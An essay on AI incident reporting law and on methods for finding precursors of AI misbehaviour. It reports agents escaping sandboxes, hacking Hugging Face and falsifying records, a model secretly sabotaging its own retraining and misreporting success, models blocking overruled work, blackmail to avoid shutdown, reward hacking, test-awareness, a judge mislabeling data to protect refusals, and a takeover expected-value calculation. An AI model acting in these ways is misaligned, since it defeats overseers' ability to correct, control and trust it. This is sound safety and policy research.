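California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the state amended it to follow California's law closely. Illinois has also passed a law on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

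Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| | California: SB 53, as enacted | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
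| What developers must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Much the same as California | "Serious incidents" that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
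| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for the 24-hour reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Do near misses count? | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a much greater risk | Much the same as California | Not by themselves, but a report on a serious incident should include data on related near misses |
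| Do training, evaluation and internal use count? | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle |

California's four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
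- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. Only the fourth covers a precursor, and it excludes deception during an evaluation that the developer designed to provoke it.

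California's largest developers must also send the state, normally every three months, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary could mention precursors, but the law does not require developers to list them.

### Why California and the EU heard different things about Hugging Face

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified EU authorities about it.

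The first three parts of California's definition clearly did not apply. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents took private code rather than model weights. The fourth part is harder to rule out. The agents had got around OpenAI's controls, and some had falsified their own records. But they escaped mainly by exploiting technical weaknesses, and OpenAI says that the falsified records did not affect its monitoring. For the fourth part to apply, officials would also have had to decide that the break-in demonstrated a materially greater chance of a catastrophe. Their conclusion is defensible, although a stricter regulator could have pointed to hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack that nobody had ordered.

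*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a lower threshold. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if there was no deception or injury. That wording fits the break-in much better, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's legislature passed similar wording in 2025, then replaced it with a version closer to California's.

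OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In the EU, the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover the break-in either. The break-in did not kill anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and lawyers could dispute whether copying private code is serious harm to property. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers it more clearly because its deadlines explicitly apply to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems. The Code also applies throughout a model's lifecycle, including during tests like the one the agents were taking. OpenAI may have sent the notification out of caution, so it does not prove that the company was obliged to send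 it.

The deadlines mattered less than the threshold for reporting. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in. If each law had applied from that day, the company would have had until 23 July to report in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. It told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates.

A report in May or June might have been more useful, but none of the three laws clearly required one, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed. Even if a regulator had not acted on it in time, staff who had to write such a report would probably have had to tell OpenAI's leaders about the message board. By OpenAI's account, those leaders did not know about it or understand its significance.

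In all three places, the deadline depends on when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that does not look for incidents has little to report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which the delay came mostly from slow detection. In July an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, but even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened it by only a few days. To shorten it further, a law would have to make developers search their records regularly.

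### What the White House has asked for

The US federal government took several steps towards incident reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications on a live government website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system through which AI companies would report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss any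 new laws or rules at the meeting, but it started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology.

The next day, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers: NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency, and CISA, which helps to protect civilian computer networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For reporting, the agencies ask developers to coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

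The document's definitions reach much further than the state laws do:

- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, and it can happen during development, evaluation or use.
- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

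Under these definitions, the agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May probably had a near miss. The agents that got online by 26 May had almost certainly caused a control incident, about six weeks before any agents touched Hugging Face. In broader safety terms, that incident was still only a precursor, because it had not yet done serious harm. A developer that followed the guidance would therefore report some precursors as near misses and others as control incidents.

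The word "significant" is still open to interpretation. The agencies tell developers to write their own severity criteria, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until developers agree on how to rate severity, two companies could treat identical events differently.

The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker directed. If an agent obeys instructions that someone hid in an email, as in the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft's office assistant, the agencies do not treat this primarily as a control incident. The distinction helps investigators separate models that were tricked from models that overstepped by themselves, but a developer would want to collect both, because the same missing safeguard might have stopped either. The actions of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack because other agents encouraged them would presumably still count as control incidents, since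 another of the company's agents is neither the operator nor an outside attacker.

Federal policy was still unsettled in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. On 12 November the task force discussed rewarding companies for reporting, and accounts of the discussion differ on which companies it had in mind:

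- Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, describes an effort to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI.
- Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) similarly describes limits on liability for the victims of such attacks. The task force wanted agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report weaknesses and incidents in good faith.
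- A Chinese financial news site, 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), describes the plan as a way to get AI companies to report major security incidents, and as a reversal of the administration's earlier threats.

A promise not to punish a hospital that reports being hacked might help reveal how attackers use AI, but it would not necessarily protect a developer whose own agent did the hacking. Only a promise that covers developers would encourage them to report their agents' near misses.

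### Near misses in other countries

Governments elsewhere have done little to make AI developers report near misses. China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents, introduced in November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report. But the rules define an incident by the harm it does to systems, data and society, so an attack that a safeguard blocks would normally not have to be reported.

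In a 2024 think tank proposal, the researcher Tommy Shaffer Shane recommended that the British government's technology department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The proposal placed no duty on developers.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions in 2024 that distinguish an AI incident, which causes harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. This is close to the distinction between an accident and a precursor, but the definitions do not require anyone to report. Not all researchers make the same distinction. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, and they found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

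### What developers have promised

OpenAI's voluntary policy, which it announced on 16 September 2026, reaches further down the scale of severity than the laws do. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misbehaviour by a model. Safety and alignment teams then place it on one of three tracks, as Fried and Sabin report:

| Track | Target for telling the public |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
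| Minor investigation | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation, usually for complex cases involving other organisations | Longer |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. The company says it favours openness even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. That is sensible for precursors, whose importance is often unclear at first.

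The cases OpenAI published alongside the policy support this reading. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The behaviour apparently harmed nobody, but another developer could search its own records for it.

However, OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and the slowest track would usually apply when an agent has affected another company. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably go there. The policy also gives no outsider the power to check which cases OpenAI chose not to publish. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards.

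Other commitments are less specific about precursors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information with one another about weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including a model's ability to act autonomously. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice.

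In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies also signed an accord with the White House. According to 金融界, the accord supports outside audits and safeguards against unintended model behaviour, but it is not binding. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

In May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, the Frontier Model Forum argued that developers should mostly share precursors voluntarily. It would keep mandatory reports for incidents that meet a precise definition, because it fears that a broader duty would do several kinds of damage:

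- Regulators might receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones.
- Companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their reports.
- Companies might stop talking frankly to one another if sharing a warning could trigger a legal duty to report it.
- Tight deadlines might produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a full explanation of the causes.

The Forum adds that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond. Three Mile Island supports this point, because the NRC had investigated the earlier event at Davis-Besse but did not warn the companies that ran the reactors.

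GovAI reached the opposite conclusion in September. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main reason is that the existing laws failed to reveal the incidents of 2026. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and better ways to trace an agent's actions to its developer. Developers would have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they had made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

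To encourage candour, GovAI would test safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already proposed such protection for developers worried about legal exposure. Hoefer explains that they might worry because a good report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know.

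Nuclear power provides the best evidence against the Forum's fear of too many reports. American plants must report many kinds of events that harm nobody, yet the NRC's analysts had only 165 event reports to consider for 2024, because the categories are fairly precise. The Forum is right that vague wording causes trouble, but that is a reason to define categories of near miss precisely, not to make reporting voluntary.

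The Forum's argument that voluntary reporting encourages candour is stronger. Pilots tell NASA's confidential reporting system about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed, and a law could not easily force them to do so. But companies do not always join voluntary schemes, as NASA found with the railways.

The Forum says its scheme has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but its brief gives no examples. The scheme was already running in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff noticed the message board. Yet Anthropic began searching for similar cases only after OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in. This is weak evidence against voluntary sharing in general, because OpenAI's own leaders apparently did not understand the warnings. But it suggests that a channel between companies is not enough when a warning has not spread within the company that received it.

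A legal duty to report would have the same weakness unless it specified events that staff could recognise without judging their importance. For example, staff could recognise that an agent in an isolated test had reached the internet, but an engineer on call could not easily judge whether an event had "materially increased catastrophic risk". Somebody would also have to check the logs, a job like that of the NRC's resident inspectors.

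Mandatory and confidential reporting could each be right for different events. A mandatory rule suits the actions of AI agents, which leave records that an inspector could check, while a confidential scheme like aviation's suits staff mistakes that leave no such record. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems in other sectors to argue for combining different kinds of report.

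A safe harbour could apply to both kinds of event, but it would need limits. NASA's scheme does not protect pilots who commit crimes or have accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report against the developer that filed it, but still let them use the underlying logs. A developer would then lose little by reporting, but would still be responsible for serious harm.

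Even a well-designed reporting requirement for frontier developers would miss some precursors. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's new regulation by calling for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such models can run on anyone's computer, so the company that trained them may have no logs to search. The worm's intended victims might be the first to notice a near miss, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them to report it.

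## Can AI developers create precursors in tests instead of waiting for them?

Reporting rules only help with events that have already happened, but some industries also provoke failures on purpose. Airlines simulate engine failures in flight simulators to see how crews respond. Netflix wrote a program that randomly shuts down its own servers so that engineers discover weaknesses during working hours, when they are ready to fix them. AI developers can similarly give a model the chance to misbehave where it can do no real harm, then write rules against any misbehavior they find.

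Airlines, though, know from experience that engines fail and how an aircraft behaves when one does, whereas AI developers have to guess which situations will cause their models' worst behavior.

### Tempting a model to misbehave

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe newer experiments of this kind in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). They imagined situations in which an agent could do harm and used an AI auditor called Petri to simulate the agent's colleagues and software. They read the results and revised the scenarios until they found clear misbehaviour. Then they ran each scenario 20 times per model and had another AI model classify the outcomes.

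In one scenario, an agent is a researcher on a team at an AI company that plans to remove the parts of a model associated with introspection. The agent has objected that the model could no longer say that it withdraws its consent, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that its colleagues would notice if it cancelled the job and would restart it. It instead replaced a file that the job needed with one full of zeros, so the training ran without removing anything, and then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked whether the job had used the approved file.

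Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and it did so once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

These figures are a poor guide to which model is safest. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model may have behaved well only because nobody had searched as hard for its weaknesses. Such tests also do not show how common the behaviour is in real use, as Kasneci and Kasneci point out about the 2025 experiments.

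A developer could still draw two useful rules from the single run with the zeros. The software should refuse any file that does not match the approved one, and someone should ask specific questions about what a job used before accepting its results. Both rules would catch honest mistakes as well as sabotage.

The 2025 blackmail experiments did lead Anthropic to change its safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that this training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the models had little practice behaving well while using tools. Anthropic first tried training a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three staged tests after different kinds of extra training.

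| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About the same, with 1/28 as much text |

The advice was the most useful because it was so unlike the test. A model that resists blackmail after practising on blackmail scenarios may have learned only about blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training on scenarios like the test repeats the mistake of writing a rule about sandbags when any magnetic object near the scanner is a hazard.

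Anthropic now uses the broader methods on all its main models and adds tools to some of the conversations it uses for safety training. This is good evidence that a staged failure can lead to a better procedure without anyone being hurt first. It is weaker evidence that the procedure prevents accidents, because later Claude models still broke into real organisations' systems in 2026.

### Building a model with a known flaw

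Staged scenarios can show that a model misbehaves, but not always why. To study causes, researchers train a model to have a flaw and compare it with one that lacks the flaw. They call the flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Outsiders could not check this on Anthropic's models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment on four models that anyone can download. They gave the models hard programming problems with a weakness in the grading. A program could pass, for instance, by exiting with a success signal before the tests ran.

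In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the cheats to four models and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat anyway. In another version, the models first read roughly 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, and only two went on to cheat. For comparison, the researchers gave models the same training on problems where the cheats did not work.

Some of the cheating models became much more willing to frame a colleague. One did so in 65% of attempts, but a second copy trained the same way from a different random starting point did so in only 39%. On most other tests, even the worst models misbehaved less than 10% of the time. In a third version, which combined the descriptions and the documents, the largest model misbehaved less overall than a comparison model. Some models also became worse after reading the documents, before they had learned to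 cheat.

Cheating can therefore spread into other misbehaviour, but not reliably, and a result from one company's models may not hold for another's. Removing tasks that reward cheating is still a sensible rule, since cheating is a problem in itself. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to remove such tasks, but it announced this in its report on the 2026 break-ins, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier experiments influenced the decision.

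Researchers can also use flawed models to test how well auditors find flaws. A developer that searches a model for hidden objectives and finds none cannot tell whether the model is sound or the search was poor. If researchers plant a flaw first, they know what the search should find. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier exercise of this kind, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The paper extends the idea to many kinds of flaw so that researchers can compare their tools.

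A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, though. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. The more openly a model expressed its bias, the more often the auditor found it by questioning the model, with a correlation of 0.79. An inspection method that works well on such models could still miss a flaw that rarely shows in a model's answers.

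### Replaying real conversations

Both these methods start with a problem somebody has already imagined. OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations, can also reveal problems nobody thought to look for.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* covers about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed their predictions before looking at the rates in real use. In 13 comparisons from earlier releases where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

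According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

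For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed, which somewhat favored that assumption. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's forecast was closer in eight of 11 cases.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that replay can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's researchers later showed that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says replay cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. It also says the method has already informed safeguards and release decisions, but does not name any.

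### Are the tests realistic enough?

Many staged scenarios are contrived. For example, an agent might find an incriminating email when its usual ways of objecting are closed and the deadline is tonight. Such scenarios can still have value, because real accidents often need unlikely combinations too, but the rate of misbehaviour in them is a poor estimate of the rate anywhere else.

Scenarios also become less useful as tests once they are famous. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two scenarios from 2025, and every model it tested clearly refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. The models may have become safer, or they may have learned to handle a situation that people had discussed publicly for a year. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

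Developers can also fail to stage the situation that matters. Anthropic says that its pre-release tests did not predict the break-ins of 2026. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

A more basic difficulty is that models can often tell when they are in a test. OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six kinds of conventional test. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

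A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote about being tested in 27% of its reasoning traces, compared with 0.02% in real use. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

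Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that provides better evidence. The model never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but it resorted to blackmail about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed internal activity representing awareness of being tested. At least some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

Replay largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the original code and examples of past responses. When a detector had to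 pick the real record from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the code and examples, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

Staged tests can also be made more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. To make such tests harder for models to recognise, the UK AI Security Institute built a tool on top of Petri that imitates real use.

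However, if no agent has yet had the chance to disable its own monitoring, developers have no record of this happening to replay. They have to invent the situation, which makes a model more likely to recognise it as a test.

### Losing the warning sign

If a developer finds misbehaviour in a test and trains against it by penalising only the visible sign, the model may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. The hazard would then remain, but the developer would have lost the precursor that warned of it.

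The risk is greatest for a model that works out what its grader rewards and acts on it, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. Such a model would do well on any test it recognised, and more training on tests would teach it more about graders. A warning sign can also disappear even if training doesn't penalise it. In some runs by Golechha and colleagues, models cheated while their reasoning traces described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

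One reply is to keep some tests and signals out of training and use them only for measurement. Kutasov and colleagues give this as a reason not to train on the blackmail scenarios. Training on them lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate tests, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. The drawback of holding tests back is that developers must leave out the best examples of a failure, which are also tempting material for correcting it. The approach also fails if developers keep adjusting the rest of their training until the model passes.

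Developers can also lose warning signs if they rely on AI to read the results. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had complied. When told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, compared with 28% when it wasn't told this.

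Judges from other developers made far fewer such errors, between 1% and 14%, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%. In most of the remaining cases, it gave no valid label, usually because it refused. Missing labels are a much smaller problem than wrong ones because developers can see which labels are missing. Developers can easily apply two lessons from this experiment by not telling an AI judge what its labels will be used for and by giving it a way to decline.

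### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

A worrying test result often arrives when a company is about to release a model, and staff can always find a reason to think that the scenario was unrealistic. To help prevent this, the developer can commit beforehand to pausing or adding a safeguard if a test produces a specified result. Older industries work in a similar order. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that organisations following standard practice choose their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risks. They count decisions about accepting risk and releasing models among the areas where frontier AI still has unsolved problems.

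At least one such trigger has led to a new safeguard. Anthropic had promised stronger protections for any model that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, so it released the model with those protections. The commitment led Anthropic to act on test results before an accident, though nobody can tell whether doing so prevented one.

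That trigger concerned what a model can do. A trigger based on what a model tends to do is harder to write, partly because the test result depends so much on chance. Suppose a developer promises to delay a release if an agent sabotages its work in more than 5% of staged runs, and the agent's true rate is 10%. In a test of 20 runs, the agent would have about a 39% chance of passing, which requires sabotage in at most one run. In a test of 200 runs, its chance of passing would be only about 1%. The developer therefore has to commit to a number of runs as well as a threshold.

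The developer also has to set the scenario in advance without revealing it to the people who train the model, or they may end up training the model to pass. An outside tester could keep the scenario secret until the test. If an AI judge counts the failures, nobody should tell it that another failure will delay the release.

The record for this second kind of trigger is poor so far. No test result stopped the models that broke into real systems in 2026, and the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer came after the break-ins. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is also an advance commitment, but it applies to events that are already under way. OpenAI could make a similar commitment for tests by publishing its replay forecasts before a release and stating what rate would delay it. The company could still change this self-imposed commitment, but outsiders would be able to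 see that it had.

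## Do these methods still work if the first accident cannot be undone?

Airlines, reactor operators and oil companies have missed precursors and then corrected their rules after an accident. Nobody could do that after an irrecoverable accident, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Some researchers think lessons from weaker AI systems will mostly carry over to dangerous ones, while others expect those lessons to fail the first time a system is capable of causing such an accident.

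### The argument that nobody gets a second try

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Societies usually handle danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom called this approach "unworkable" for existential risks because there is no chance to learn from the error. People would have to foresee these threats and pay to prevent them before they had done any harm. This would be difficult because our instincts and institutions developed through experience of dangers that left survivors, such as epidemics and earthquakes. Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that even a tiny reduction in these risks would be worth an enormous amount.

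This argument rules out learning from the irrecoverable accident itself, but not from precursors, which are one source of the foresight Bostrom wanted. A more recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, casts more doubt on learning from precursors. It divides the future into the time before AI can kill everyone or resist correction and the time after. Developers can run tests only before that point, but their methods have to work after it.

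*A Closer Look at Before And After*, part of the book's online supplement, explains this with an analogy. Suppose you might make your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so his good behaviour there tells you little about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they could not test beforehand, as some space probe designers have. But those engineers had strong theories of how their machines worked, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

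Some critics took this to mean that work on today's models is irrelevant. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, rejects that reading in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and there was time for only one attempt to deflect it, everything engineers had learned from earlier spacecraft would help, but that one attempt would still have to succeed.

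The case against relying on precursors combines four claims, and evidence bears on each of them differently:

- Developers have no irrecoverable accident against which to check their estimates.
- AI systems will behave differently once they can overpower people.
- A dangerous system could hide its precursors.
- Developers replace their models before they have learned the lessons of the old ones.

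### Estimating a risk without an accident

Having no accident to study makes safety work harder, but engineers in other fields have done it. American nuclear engineers had estimated the danger from small leaks before one damaged the core at Three Mile Island.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. I agree that they have to decide, but the comparison understates how much more the shuttle engineers knew. They had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine, and they knew what would happen if a seal failed completely.

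A common objection is that if tiny probabilities of extinction count, anyone can block anything by imagining a bad enough outcome. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection only if those claims deserve some trust, which sceptics dispute.

Two such sceptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that more research could settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. On this view, precursors are useful even to people who doubt the danger,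 because they could help show whether it exists. But they are much less decisive than measurements of an asteroid's path. If no agent had ever tried to leave its sandbox, that would have been only mildly reassuring, and the attempts in 2026 do not show that a later system could defeat humanity.

### Would behaviour change suddenly?

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that AI capabilities have grown quickly but continuously. If that continues, AI will cause a series of increasingly large accidents long before it could kill everyone. Barak thinks humanity could still fail by explaining these accidents away, but it would have had many chances to avoid that failure.

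One reply to Barak is that smooth growth in ability need not produce smooth changes in behaviour. Suppose an AI system would gain 1 unit of whatever it values from a successful takeover and lose 9 units from a failed one, because its developers would retrain it. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile only if:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

This requires p to be above 90%. If p is 10%, 50% and 95% for three successive versions, the first two make no attempt, so their developers see a perfect safety record. The third makes the attempt and probably succeeds.

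The result depends on the system having a lot to lose. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon with a version that has different aims might lose almost nothing by failing. If the loss were 0.1 units instead of 9, an attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above about 9%. An attempt with a chance near 9% would usually fail, and people would get a warning.

The sudden change also requires a system that estimates its chances well, cares about little except the takeover and is willing to wait. Barak finds this combination unlikely, especially if one model has to hold back so that a later model can act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit Barak's expectations better. They broke into a real company for the sake of a test, although they could expect to gain little and left extensive records. However, recorded incidents would look like this whether or not more patient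 systems are possible, because a system that waited successfully would not be among them.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study and systems that could end human control. They may be assuming that machine intelligence will jump at some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew. Without such a jump, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer.

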